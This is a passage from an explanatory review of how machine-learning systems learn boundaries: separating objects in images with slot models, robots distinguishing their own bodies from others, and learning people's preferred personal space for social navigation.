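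Chatzisavvas and colleagues start with a fixed number of slots and merge the surplus ones. Their program measures how much every two slots' shares of the patches overlap, merges the pair with the most overlap, and repeats until no pair's overlap exceeds a threshold that it estimates from the data. This raised DINOSAUR's mBO from 44.0 to 47.8 on PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which people outlined the objects, and from 42.4 to 48.4 on MOVi-C, whose scenes have 3 to 10 objects.

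Bock, Schüßler and colleagues (2026), in *MUFASA*, trace some errors to using only the last of DINO's 12 layers. In one photograph, features from the tenth layer put a person and a dog in the same slot. Later layers separated them but included bits of background. Their method runs Slot Attention on several layers and combines the matching slots. They report the best results so far for unsupervised models on PASCAL VOC, MOVi-C and COCO, a collection of more crowded photographs.

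Models still make many errors despite these gains. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) compared four models on COCO, and the best had an mBO of 36. A mask the same size as the object would get that score by covering 53 percent of it. *SSR* (2026) lists the remaining errors as objects split between slots, neighbouring objects merged into one, and masks that spill into a similar background.

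Better masks don't necessarily make slots more useful. Singh and colleagues connected slot models to a language model and asked it questions about images. On one standard test, the best slot model reached 66 percent accuracy with seven slots, compared with 71 percent for all 196 patch vectors from DINOv2, DINO's successor, and 45 percent for random noise. The model with the best masks did worse than an older one with poorer masks. Across the four models, the rank correlation between mask quality and accuracy was −0.2, but so few models show little beyond the absence of a strong link.

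### Models trained on outlines

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that supervised models have largely solved the problem of separating objects. They tested two models that learn from outlines, the Segment Anything Model (SAM) and High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES), on MOVi scenes without first training them on such scenes. The program that rendered the scenes supplies the true outlines.

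| Model | Images with outlines used in training | MOVi-C: FG-ARI | MOVi-C: mBO | MOVi-E: FG-ARI | MOVi-E: mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | None | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| SlotDiffusion | None | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| Fine-tuned DINOSAUR | None | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 151,000 | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 11 million | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The gap is modest in FG-ARI but very large in mBO, especially on MOVi-E, whose scenes have 11 to 23 objects, so the supervised models are better mainly at placing edges. Rubinstein and colleagues also used the masks to cut out single objects before classifying them, so that a misleading background would not affect the result. On one such test, accuracy was 78.5 percent with HQES masks and 71.5 percent with masks from the fine-tuned DINOSAUR. Choosing which mask contains the relevant object remains a problem.

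*Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2024) compared unsupervised models with a restricted version of SAM that had a smaller encoder and a fixed number of masks. This version fell behind the unsupervised models on many data sets. The comparison is fair as a test of methods, but someone who wants good masks has no reason to restrict SAM in this way.

Slots and segmenters also have different purposes. *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) uses slots because they divide the whole image into a few regions and provide a vector for each, whereas SAM provides only masks and needs different settings for each image. Rubinstein and colleagues' method produces these vectors by running an image encoder on each cut-out, so only the objection about settings seems strong. *Scene-Agnostic Object-Centric Representation Learning for 3D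 Gaussian Splatting* (2026) found that SAM2, the successor to SAM, gave sharper masks than the paper's slot-based method but missed objects that came into view later unless a person prompted it again.

Some researchers who want object vectors no longer require the network to find the objects. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) examines a model that groups patches by matching them to learned categories, which puts two objects of the same category in one group. The paper's own method therefore starts from supplied masks.

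The table makes SAM's success look more relevant to finding boundaries without a person to draw them than it is. SAM learned where to put edges from a huge number of examples that go back to human annotators, so its accuracy shows that a network can learn people's conventions and apply them to new scenes. Whether the images alone determine those boundaries is a separate question, which has a partial mathematical answer.

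### When the objects can be recovered

In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) treat an image as the output of an unknown function f, whose inputs are slots z_1 to z_K, each containing the properties of one object. They ask when a network that receives only images can recover those slots.

Without restrictions on f, perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that each slot corresponds to one object. Suppose that every image contains two discs and that only their heights, h₁ and h₂, vary. A network could store h₁ in one slot and h₂ in the other, or the sum h₁ + h₂ in one and the difference h₁ − h₂ in the other. It could redraw every image perfectly from either pair, but in the second case neither slot corresponds to a disc.

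Brady and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call compositionality, which requires each pixel to respond to at most one slot. Changing the sum moves both discs, and so does changing the difference, so the second version violates it. They measure violations with

$$C = \sum_{n}\sum_{k<j} \left\|\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k}\right\| \left\|\frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j}\right\|$$

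which multiplies the sensitivity of pixel n to one slot by its sensitivity to another. C is zero exactly when no pixel responds to two slots.

Compositionality alone would still allow one slot to hold both discs. A further condition, irreducibility, says that we can't divide an object's pixels into two sets, S₁ and S₂, that carry separate information:

$$\text{rank}(J_{S_1 \cup S_2}) < \text{rank}(J_{S_1}) + \text{rank}(J_{S_2})$$

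J is the matrix of the pixels' responses to the numbers in the slot, and its rank is the number of independent ways in which the pixels can change. The pixels of each disc can change in one way, and those of the two discs together can change in two, so the two sides of the condition are equal and the discs are separate objects. The top and bottom halves of a single disc can also change in one way each, but together they can change in only one way because both depend on the same height, so the disc is one object. The left side can never exceed the right (*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, 2023), so the condition rules out only equality.

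If f meets both conditions, a network recovers the true slots, apart from their order and the way each encodes its contents, provided that it can convert images to slots and back without loss, its decoder is compositional, and its slots have no spare room. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one of the network's slots generates parts of two objects. Those parts share no information, so the slot would need more room than a single object takes up. The slots together have only just enough room for the scene, so some of the information has to go into another slot. Some pixels then depend on two slots, which compositionality forbids.

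The theorem allows objects to be statistically dependent. Brady and colleagues point out that a coffee cup in a scene makes a table more likely, although the cup and table are separate objects. A method that groups variables by mutual information, as Unsupervised Agent Discovery does, could easily merge the two into one object.

Experiments on images of two to four simple shapes fit the theory. Across MONet, Slot Attention and a third model, slots generally matched the true objects better when both the reconstruction error and C were lower. However, each slot had 16 dimensions, although five numbers are enough to describe an object, and the slots also stored information about other objects, which the decoder apparently didn't use.

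Photographs break the conditions more seriously. A pixel on a wine glass depends on both the glass and whatever is behind it, and a pixel in a reflection depends on both the surface and the reflected object. The theory doesn't yet fully cover objects that partly hide one another. DINOSAUR may be even further from meeting the conditions, because each DINO vector can contain information from the whole image. The theorem explains why reconstruction can be enough to separate objects in simple scenes, but it doesn't guarantee this for photographs.

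### What counts as one object

Brady and colleagues note that there is no universally agreed definition of an object. Under their conditions, a cup and its handle are one object even if they have different colours, because they share a position. A slot model with spare slots may still assign one to the handle. SAM's masks become finer or coarser depending on its settings.

The people in a crowd can move independently, so each is a separate object under irreducibility. A model with seven slots would have to merge some people in a crowd of 30. But for analyzing a painting's composition, one region for the whole crowd may be more useful.

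Whether a hand holding a hammer counts as one object or two depends on the collection of images. The theorem assumes that every combination of slot values can occur. If the hammer sometimes lies on the bench and sometimes sits in the hand at various angles, the hand and the hammer can be two objects, even if they usually appear together. If every image shows the same grip, the hand's position determines the hammer's, and the two become one object. A model that relies on motion could merge them while a carpenter swings the hammer in a video, and separate them once she puts it down.

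## Robots that learn where their own body ends

A robot filming its own arm has a record of the commands it sent to its motors, which a network given video of a carpenter lacks. Anything that moves when the robot sends a command and stays still otherwise is probably part of the robot. Roboticists call this link between command and visible effect "contingency".

### Self, other agent or inanimate

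Gold and Scassellati (2007), in *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, tested the principle on Nico, a humanoid robot with the proportions of a one-year-old child. About every five seconds, Nico swept its arm to a random position, which took about a second. A program removed the unchanging background from the camera images and compared three explanations for each remaining patch, at about nine frames per second:

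- **Inanimate:** the patch seems to move with a small fixed probability, whatever the robot does.
- **Self:** the probability of movement depends on whether the robot's motors are running.
- **Another agent:** the same as self, except that the program can't observe the motors and has to infer from the movement when they are running.

In four minutes of watching its arm, the program learned that inanimate things appear to move in 2 percent of frames, and that its own arm appears to move in 73 percent of frames with the motors on and 11 percent with them off. The self explanation then gives a patch's movements the probability

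$$P(\text{movements} \mid \text{self}) = \prod_t P(M_t \mid \Phi_t)$$

where M_t records whether the patch moved in frame t and Φ_t whether the motors were running.

Suppose the motors run in the middle four of eight frames, and a patch moves in exactly those four. Under the self explanation, the probability of this is 0.73⁴ × 0.89⁴, or 0.18. Under the inanimate explanation, it is 0.02⁴ × 0.98⁴, or about 1 in 7 million. Under the other-agent explanation, it is a sum over every way hidden motors could have switched on and off. If they switch with Nico's own rhythm of one second in five, the sum is 0.0017. Gold and Scassellati start with probabilities of 0.8 for inanimate and 0.1 for each of the others. Combining these with the three probabilities above gives the first row below, and the other rows are calculated the same way.

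| Robot's motors | Patch | Self | Another agent | Inanimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On in frames 3–6 | Moves in frames 3–6 | 99.1% | 0.9% | Under 0.1% |
| Off throughout | Moves in frames 3–6 | 5.1% | 94.8% | Under 0.1% |
| On in frames 3–6 | Never moves | Under 0.1% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| On in frames 3–6 | Moves in frames 4–7 | 83.5% | 16.5% | Under 0.1% |
| On in frames 3–6 | Moves in frames 5–8 | 10.8% | 89.2% | Under 0.1% |

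After the four minutes, the researchers fixed the learned probabilities and put Nico in front of a mirror. The program classified the mirror image as self after one complete arm movement. It classified an experimenter, who sat, drank water or juggled, as another agent. Both results held in all 20 trials. But removing the background also removed anything that had never moved, so Nico could identify its arm but not the rest of its body.

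### Learning the body's shape

To plan a movement, a robot needs to predict which space its body will fill. A robot's learned model of its own shape and motion is called a self-model. Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a well-known early example in 2006, in *Resilient machines through continuous self-modeling*. Their four-legged robot moved its joints, measured how its body tilted, and looked for simulated bodies that would have tilted the same way. It then chose the next movement for which the remaining candidates predicted the most different tilts. For instance, lifting a leg may tilt the body about equally whether or not the lower part is missing, but pushing down with the leg would tilt it differently in the two cases. The robot used its best model to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, it revised the model and found a different gait.

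Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) argue in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* that such models predict only quantities chosen in advance, such as tilt, so they may not help with later tasks like reaching through a crowded space. Their model takes a robot arm's joint angles a and any point x in space, and returns the distance F(x, a) from that point to the arm's surface. The arm's boundary in a given pose is the set of points where F is zero.

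Five depth cameras recorded the real arm in 7,888 random poses, taking about eight seconds per pose. Training pushed F towards zero at the measured surface points and away from zero elsewhere. The predictions were accurate to about one percent of the workspace. In simulation, a planner used the model to propose 95 paths around an obstacle, and 92 of them avoided a collision. A robot could use the same calculation to predict how close its elbow will come to a bystander.

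The model can also help diagnose damage. The researchers unplugged one motor, leaving its joint stuck at 90 degrees, and searched for the joint angles that best explained the arm's visible shape. The search put that joint near 90 degrees whatever the command, so the motor was at fault. When they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands but the arm's shape still didn't match the model's prediction, which meant that the body itself had changed. Fifty new poses and about eight minutes of training were enough to update the model.

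Hu, Lin and Lipson's *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. Their network predicts how solid each point in space is for given joint angles, draws the resulting silhouette, and compares it with the real one. They trained and tested it on 12,000 small frames of arms with four joints. It predicted unseen silhouettes better than a method that reused the training image with the closest joint angles. After they fitted an arm with a bent link, further training on new frames made the model match the body again.

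These errors are in pixels, and a silhouette can be accurate even when the modelled body is not, because an arm that is slightly longer and slightly farther from the camera can look the same. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) therefore uses images from several angles for the arm's appearance, and a few measured positions of its end to locate the joint axes in real units. On a real six-joint arm, the median error in predicting the end's position was 6.4 mm, compared with 11.7 mm for a calibrated version of the arm's nominal model. Extreme poses remain difficult. In *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025), a wider range of joint angles made self-modelling much harder and the results worse.

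A more serious limitation for finding boundaries is that people had often already separated the robot from its surroundings. Chen and colleagues cut off the depth data at a preset limit around the arm, and Hu and colleagues picked out the arm by colour. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found in *Robust Visual Embodiment* that the colour method failed in cluttered scenes and that blur and image noise sharply reduced the model's accuracy. They replaced the colour method with a network trained on correct outlines of the robot, so the robot still did not learn the boundary from its own experience.

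### Picking out one body among several

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, use contingency to supply the missing outline. They placed a humanoid with 29 joints in front of a fixed camera, next to a person, and in simulation paired it with an identical robot. A general-purpose segmentation model outlined both bodies without indicating which was the robot. Training then worked as follows:

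1. One network turns the robot's joint angles and heading into a vector, and another does the same for each silhouette.
2. The program averages the two silhouette vectors, giving nearly all the weight to the one that better matches the joint vector.
3. Training adjusts the networks so that this average matches the joint angles from the same frame better than averages from other frames do.

The bystander's pose is unrelated to the robot's joint angles, so giving weight to the bystander makes step 3 harder. The weight therefore shifts to the robot's own silhouette without any labels. Because the method compares poses instead of movement, it can also identify a robot that is standing still.

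The program chose the right body in 99.69 percent of test frames with a person and 99.50 percent of those with the identical robot. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 43 and 62 percent on the same images and joint angles. Guessing would score about 50 percent. The comparison is uneven because GPT-5.5 had no training on this robot, while the program had trained on thousands of frames.

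The researchers then trained a self-model on the silhouettes the program had chosen. Its predicted silhouettes overlapped the true ones by 0.902 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as with perfect training outlines. When the researchers swapped in the other body in 10 percent of the frames, the overlap fell to 0.867, and at 50 percent it fell to 0.107. Using the model, the real robot reached for a lamp placed at different spots on a table. Its hand was 51 mm from the target on average, and came within 100 mm, close enough to switch the lamp on, in 44 of 50 attempts.

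### Learning what each command moves

In reinforcement learning, the related idea of contingency awareness means learning which parts of the screen an agent controls. Marc Bellemare, Joel Veness and Michael Bowling studied it in Atari games in 2012. One way to learn this is to train a network to predict, from two successive frames, which action the agent took. If the actions are random, only the pixels they affected can help, so the network learns to use the regions the agent controls. But if the agent always chases the ball, the network can predict the action from the ball's position, even though the agent hasn't affected the ball. The delay between the action and the measured effect also matters, because a paddle responds to the joystick at once but a ball responds only after the paddle hits it.

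Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera*, also rely on random commands, and learn how far each command moves each point. Given an image I, their network assigns every point x in space a matrix J, called a Jacobian, such that

$$\delta x = J(x, I)\,\delta u$$

where δu is a small change in the commands and δx is the resulting movement. If a one-degree turn of a joint moves the fingertip 4 mm and the elbow 1 mm, and doesn't move the table at all, then J is 4, 1 and 0 at those points. To move the fingertip 8 mm, the controller turns the joint by two degrees.

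The method trained on two to three hours of video of each robot from 12 cameras that also measured depth. After training, it needed only one camera to control the robot. The researchers tested it on a soft pneumatic hand, a flexible wrist, a commercial hand with 16 joints and a cheap educational arm, without hand-building a model of any of them. The commercial hand's fingertips came within 4 mm of their targets, and the cheap arm's average error was below 6 mm. The method fails when a camera can't see what determines the motion, such as whether a walking robot's foot is touching the ground.

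*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) learns a similar matrix for each pixel and uses it in reverse. A video model generates footage of the task being done, and the program calculates the commands that would produce the same pixel motion. In simulation, the method succeeded in 94 percent of attempts with a robot arm and 70 percent with a 16-joint hand turning a cube, while a network that predicted the commands directly from pairs of frames never succeeded. On basic tasks with a real arm, it succeeded in 60 percent of attempts, compared with 90 percent for a model that predicts video and actions together. The same video model can serve several robots, but each robot needs its own trained matrix network.

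### Tools, shadows and copies

These methods all treat control as evidence of what belongs to the body. By that standard, a firmly gripped wrench is part of the body until the robot lets go. This helps the robot avoid collisions, since the wrench can hit things too. But if every change of tool took eight minutes of retraining, as the plastic stick did, the robot would be too slow for ordinary work. A method that keeps correcting itself from the camera works better when the tool changes. Li and colleagues glued a rod carrying 350 g of weights to their flexible robot wrist, and the wrist still reached its targets to within 7.3 mm without retraining.

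Nico's program would presumably classify the shadow of the robot's arm as self, because the shadow moves when the robot moves its arm and the program considers only when a patch moves. Depth cameras would help, since a shadow has no thickness. Touch would also help, since an object that brushes against the shadow produces no signal in the robot's skin. *Yielding self-perception in robots through sensorimotor contingencies*, by Lanillos, Dean-Leon and Cheng, combines vision, joint sensing and touch to separate sources inside a robot's body from those outside it.

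Delay causes the opposite error, in which the robot mistakes its own arm for something else. In the table, a lag of two frames, about a fifth of a second, is enough to make another agent the best explanation. Nico's confidence dipped periodically during its movements, probably because the arm took a moment to reach a visible speed. A robot can allow for a delay if it learns how long its effects usually take to appear. Gold and Scassellati use this timing to recognise self-generated motion in *Learning About the Self and Others Through Contingency*.

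A robot has the most trouble telling its own body from a second robot that copies it. The simulated test by Chen and colleagues included an identical robot, but its poses came from randomly chosen moments, so it wasn't copying the first. Their program ignores a body's position and apparent size, so a synchronised twin facing the same way would probably match the joint angles just as well. If the twin has to watch before it copies, sudden random movements would reveal its delay. If it receives the same command signal, there is no delay, and the first robot controls both bodies.

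Control can also be too narrow a criterion for what belongs to a robot's body. A robot's base or casing may never move, although a collision would damage it. Gold and Scassellati suggest using depth to connect the robot Nico's arm to the rest of its body. Requiring physical attachment would also exclude a garage door that the robot opens by radio, which would count as part of the body if control were the only criterion.

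### Mirrors and the sense of self

In Gordon Gallup's original 1970 mirror test, researchers put red dye on an unconscious chimpanzee's eyebrow and ear. When it woke and saw its reflection, it reached for the marks on its own head. Nico did nothing comparable. Its program put the real arm and the reflected arm in the same category, but didn't represent one as an image of the other. Scassellati called the method "this dumb simple algorithm" in Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*. He and Gold argue that mirror self-recognition doesn't require social understanding, and that the test may only measure how well an animal adapts to a new kind of visual feedback.

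According to Science Illustrated's *Robot learns to recognise itself in a mirror*, a later robot at Yale worked out a mirror's perspective from its arm's movements and used reflections to estimate where objects were. Justin Hart, who did the research, distinguished this from Gallup's test.

Chen and colleagues define the self as the visible body whose shape changes in agreement with the robot's internal state, and suggest that recognising it could be a foundation for imitation and for understanding other minds. The link to imitation has some support, since their robot could reproduce a person's poses with an average error of 36 mm, with external support to keep it upright. They didn't test whether the robot could attribute beliefs to anyone, including itself.

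## Learning how much space people want around them

A robot that has learned the shape of its own body can avoid touching people, but most people feel uncomfortable well before it touches them. The anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who coined the word "proxemics" in 1963 for the study of how people use space, described four zones around a person. The intimate zone reaches to about 45 cm, the personal zone to 1.2 m and the social zone to 3.6 m, and the public zone lies beyond that. His account drew mainly on middle-class Americans.

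People defend these zones by stepping back, turning away or complaining. Roboticists can write the zones into a robot as numbers, or let a program infer them from what people do and say.

### The egg-shaped cost

Hall's zones are circles. According to *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (2021), Hayduk and Kirby later proposed egg-shaped zones, because pedestrians value the space in front of them more than the space in other directions. Kirby's version gives every point near a person a discomfort cost between 0 and 1:

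$$\text{cost}(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{y^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \begin{cases}\sigma_h & \text{in front}\\ \sigma_r & \text{behind}\end{cases}$$

The person stands at the origin, x is the distance in front of or behind them, and y is the distance to the side. The three σ values set how far the discomfort spreads. *Defining Adaptive Proxemic Zones for Activity-aware Navigation* (Ginés, 2020) plots the function with a spread of 2 in front, 4/3 at the sides and 1 behind. If these are metres, the discomfort from a robot one metre away is 0.88 in front of the person, 0.75 at the side and 0.61 behind. It falls to one half at 2.35 m in front, 1.57 m at the side and 1.18 m behind.

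A path planner adds up this cost along each possible path, adds a cost for the path's length, and picks the path with the lowest total. Someone therefore has to decide how long a detour the robot should take to avoid a given amount of discomfort. *Socially Aware Motion Planning for Service Robots Using LiDAR and RGB-D Camera* (2024) suggests adjusting the height and width of the cost until the robot passes at a desirable distance, which leaves the engineer to choose the boundary.

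An egg-shaped zone doesn't suit every situation. *Efficient and Robust Pedestrian Detection using Deep Learning for Human-Aware Navigation* (2016) notes that this shape lets a robot pass too close behind somebody standing still, and uses a circle for that case. The same paper lets the robot come within arm's length to hand something over. Ginés enlarges the zone around a person in the bathroom until the robot can't enter. *EWareNet* (2020) scales the zone by the emotion it detects in a pedestrian, to allow for differences between individuals. Each rule only helps if the robot recognises the situation, and people still have to supply its numbers.

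Kirby's planner, *COMPANION* (2009), combined personal space with conventions such as keeping to one side of a hallway. The tests used simulations to check whether the robot moved in a human-like way, so they couldn't show whether people would have felt comfortable around it.

### Inferring the cost from pedestrians' paths

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards, from the paths people take to the costs that would explain them. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the paths x of everyone in an encounter the probability

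$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_i \theta_i f_i(x)\Big)$$

The features f measure travel time, speed, acceleration, closeness to obstacles and closeness to other people. The θ values are their weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two people a and b, closeness is the inverse square of the distance between them, added up over time:

$$f_{\text{close}} = \int \frac{1}{\|x_a(t) - x_b(t)\|^2}\,dt$$

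The program starts with guessed weights, samples paths from the model and compares their average features with those of the real paths. If the sampled paths come too close to people, it raises the weight on closeness. It keeps sampling and adjusting until the averages match.

Suppose a pedestrian can pass somebody at 0.5 m for one second, or take a wider path that passes at 1 m for one second but takes a second longer overall. The closeness is 4 for the first path and 1 for the wider one. If the penalty for an extra second is 1 and pedestrians take the wider path 80 percent of the time, the weight on closeness must be about 0.80, because the odds of taking the wider path are then exp(3 × 0.80 − 1), or about 4 to 1.

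A second set of weights covers whether people pass on the left or the right, and how strongly they avoid walking through a group. The researchers trained the model on an hour of recordings of four volunteers and 12 minutes of recordings of pedestrians at a hotel entrance. The volunteers walked between newspaper articles that they had to memorise, which kept their minds off their walking.

The learned model predicted people's positions in recordings not used for training better than the social forces model, which treats pedestrians as particles that push one another away. The researchers had fitted the social forces model's parameters to the same data. Ten judges then watched animated paths and said which were human. They judged 79 percent of the real paths to be human, compared with 68 percent of the learned model's and 35 percent of the social forces model's.

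The researchers also compared their model with a planner that kept a hand-set minimum distance and assumed that pedestrians would keep walking at a constant speed. The simulation replayed recordings of two people in a hallway making way for a third, and each program took the third person's place.

| Method | Closest approach | Average speed | Share of time stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned costs | 0.34 m | 0.56 m/s | 0% |
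| Planner with a 0.2 m minimum | 0.16 m | 0.49 m/s | 1% |
| Planner with a 0.8 m minimum | 0.38 m | 0.27 m/s | 60% |

The learned model kept nearly the same clearance as the cautious planner at twice the speed. However, the recorded pedestrians made way whatever the program did, which favours a model that expects cooperation. The hand-set rule was also crude and did not treat personal space as egg-shaped. The judges rated animations, so the results don't show how people felt when they met the robot.

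In *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate*, Fahad, Chen and Guo replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and trained it on a large public set of pedestrian paths. They treated these paths as expert demonstrations, which assumes that the pedestrians were walking where they wanted to.

### Copying recorded driving

Imitation learning trains a robot without first learning a cost function. A person drives the robot by remote control, and a network learns to give the command that the driver gave in the same situation. SCAND, a widely used data set of this kind, contains recordings of remotely driven robots among pedestrians. Munje, Tang and colleagues note in *SocialNav-SUB* (2025) that SCAND covers only a university campus, and that learned navigation methods often fail to generalise from small or specialised data. *NaviGAN* (2020) trains a path generator against a second network that learns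 to recognise socially acceptable paths.

The boundary in such data is the driver's guess about what passers-by will accept. In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations*, de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues (2022) removed the guess by having each user demonstrate in virtual reality how the robot should move around them. Users found a controller trained on a few of these demonstrations significantly more comfortable than classical approaches. This is the most direct evidence here that learning can beat hand-written navigation on user comfort, though a robot in a train station can't collect demonstrations from everyone it meets.

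### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. They are trained on many pictures and descriptions of people, so they might recognize that a robot shouldn't drive between two people who are talking. Since 2024, researchers have used them to judge what a robot should do. Munje and colleagues call one early system, VLM-Social-Nav, promising, but say it was tested in only a few controlled scenarios.

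In Liao, Lan and colleagues' *G2-Nav* (2026), a vision-language model judges the walkable areas and the people in view but doesn't drive the robot. The program turns the model's judgements into a cost map like the egg's, which a person can inspect. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) sorts the possible ways to connect such models to robots into five designs and marks how much evidence supports each.

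Munje and colleagues tested whether the models understand the scenes. They took 60 crowded scenes from SCAND, each 2.5 seconds long, and wrote 4,968 multiple-choice questions about where people were, how they were moving and whether they were interacting with the robot. At least five people answered the questions for each scene. An answer's score is the share of these people who chose it, so if four out of five say yes, "yes" scores 0.8.

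| Source of the answers | All questions | Questions about interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Average individual person | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The highest possible score is 0.74, because people often disagreed. The best model did slightly better than a typical individual and slightly worse than rules that used only the pedestrians' tracked positions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The questions also asked what was happening, so a model could answer them all correctly without knowing how close is too close.

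### How much preferences vary

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, 614 people in Croatia marked on a drawing how close someone could come before they felt uncomfortable. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* reports average distances of 109 cm for a stranger, 90 cm for an acquaintance and 76 cm for someone close. The standard deviation for strangers was 29 cm, so if the answers were normally distributed, about one person in six wanted strangers to stay more than 138 cm away.

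The setting can matter more than the person. In *Contextual modulation of preferred social distance during the Covid-19 pandemic*, participants wanted to be 4.64 m from a stranger, 1.72 m from someone they lived with, 2.40 m from a friend back from cycling and 3.62 m from a friend back from a trip. We can't attribute the difference between these distances and the Croatian figures to the pandemic, because the Croatian scale stopped at 2.2 m.

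*National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19* lists culture, gender, age, status and power among the other influences. Chen, Lee and Rahman (2023), in *Perceived Interpersonal Distances*, studied 100 young Taiwanese and 100 young Southeast Asians living in the same place, and found that the distance depended on the other person's gender and on mask-wearing. Personal history, which a camera can't detect, also matters. Haim-Nachum, Sopp and colleagues (2024), in *Childhood maltreatment is linked to larger preferred interpersonal distances*, found this link for both friends and strangers, across many countries. All these findings concern distances between people, and a robot may need to keep a different distance.

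### A wheelchair user and a frightened child

Suppose 95 of 100 passers-by keep 1.1 m from a robot and the other five keep 2 m. A model with one weight for closeness matches the average closeness of all 100 paths, so it has the robot pass everyone at about 1.12 m. That is almost right for the 95, but it puts the robot about 88 cm inside the boundary of the other five. More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of 1.12 m more precise.

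Kretzschmar and colleagues measure distance between two points, one per person, so the distance can be wrong for a wheelchair user even if her preferences are average. If her wheelchair extends 60 cm in front of its centre, a robot that stops 80 cm in front of the centre is 20 cm from her feet.

The model also assumes that everyone cooperates, so the robot plans its path expecting others to move aside. In one test, a pedestrian insisted on passing an obstacle on the side the robot had chosen, and the robot changed its plan and gave way. A person in a wheelchair can't sidestep, and a frightened child may freeze. The robot would probably give way to them too, but only after coming close enough to detect that they weren't moving aside.

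One remedy is to recognise what kind of person is nearby. In *Perception and Learning for Mobile Robots in Populated Environments*, Kollmitz (2021) trained a detector to distinguish pedestrians, people with crutches or walking frames, people in wheelchairs and people pushing them. She used it to guide visitors to a lift instead of the stairs. Most of the training images showed her colleagues with props, and the detector doesn't estimate how much room each person wants. Her navigation study had 13 participants aged 21 to 63, all standing in a hallway, so it doesn't show how much space wheelchair users or children want.

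### The distance people put up with

That study gives the best evidence that the distance people accept differs from the distance they want. A robot drove towards each participant at 0.4 m/s, and the participant pushed its force-sensitive shell to steer it onto their preferred path. After every two runs, the program used inverse reinforcement learning to update its costs. Kollmitz had written the personal-space cost by hand as a round version of the egg. The program learned the height and width of that cost, and how much to penalise long paths and departures from the direct route.

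Participants then watched the robot pass three times without being able to intervene. One path came from the learned costs, one was a path they had steered earlier with a joystick, and one only avoided a collision. The order was random and nobody told them which was which. All 13 rated the path that only avoided a collision as too close. Most found the other two comfortable, but many also rated them, including the path they had steered themselves, as rather too close.

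Kollmitz was surprised, and suggests that people tolerate a smaller distance when they know they can influence the robot. She also observed that participants put up with slightly unpleasant behaviour before intervening. Some who never touched the robot in the second round later said it had come too close, but the program had already counted their inaction as a demonstration of what they wanted. The size of the gap is uncertain because the study had only 13 people and one hallway. The comparison also doesn't show that learned costs beat a well-tuned egg-shaped cost, because the only hand-written alternative ignored personal space.

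Crowding can make people seem to mind closeness less than they do. In the earlier example, pedestrians took the wider path 80 percent of the time when it took one second longer. If a crowd makes that path three seconds longer, the same pedestrians, still with a weight of 0.80, take it only 35 percent of the time. A program that accounts for the longer delay still infers 0.80, but one that assumes the usual one-second delay infers 0.13, about a sixth of the true weight. Kretzschmar and colleagues include travel time in their features, which helps, but they don't include a train about to leave or a reluctance to seem rude. People in a full lift can't choose their distance, so the data contain no information about their preferences.

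This may be part of why the learned model passed people at 0.34 m when Croatians wanted 1.09 m from a stranger. Part of the difference is legitimate, because people accept less room when someone briefly walks past them in a hallway. We can't tell from the paths alone how much of the difference people accept and how much they are merely resigned to.

Robots can also distort the data they learn from. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* cites studies in which the way a robot moved changed how people moved. If people press against the wall when a robot doesn't yield, a program trained on the recordings could wrongly predict that they prefer to walk there.

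Asking people avoids some of these problems, but their answers about a drawing may not hold when a real robot approaches. Kollmitz's final test is a better approach, because people judged the robot's distance after it had driven past them and could answer "too far" as well as "too close". A program could use those ratings to correct the costs it had inferred from their pushes. For people who can't reach the robot, she proposes learning from their gaze and evasive movements. Evasive movements wouldn't help with the wheelchair user in a narrow corridor, who has no room to move away.

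## Learning who owns what and who may use it

A robot can't measure who owns the mug on a desk the way it can measure its distance from a person, because the mug looks the same after its owner gives it away. The robot has to infer ownership from who uses things, what people say about them and when they object. It also has to learn what each person may do with an object, given who owns it. For example, a guest may usually drink from the mug but not throw it out.

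### Learning from being told off

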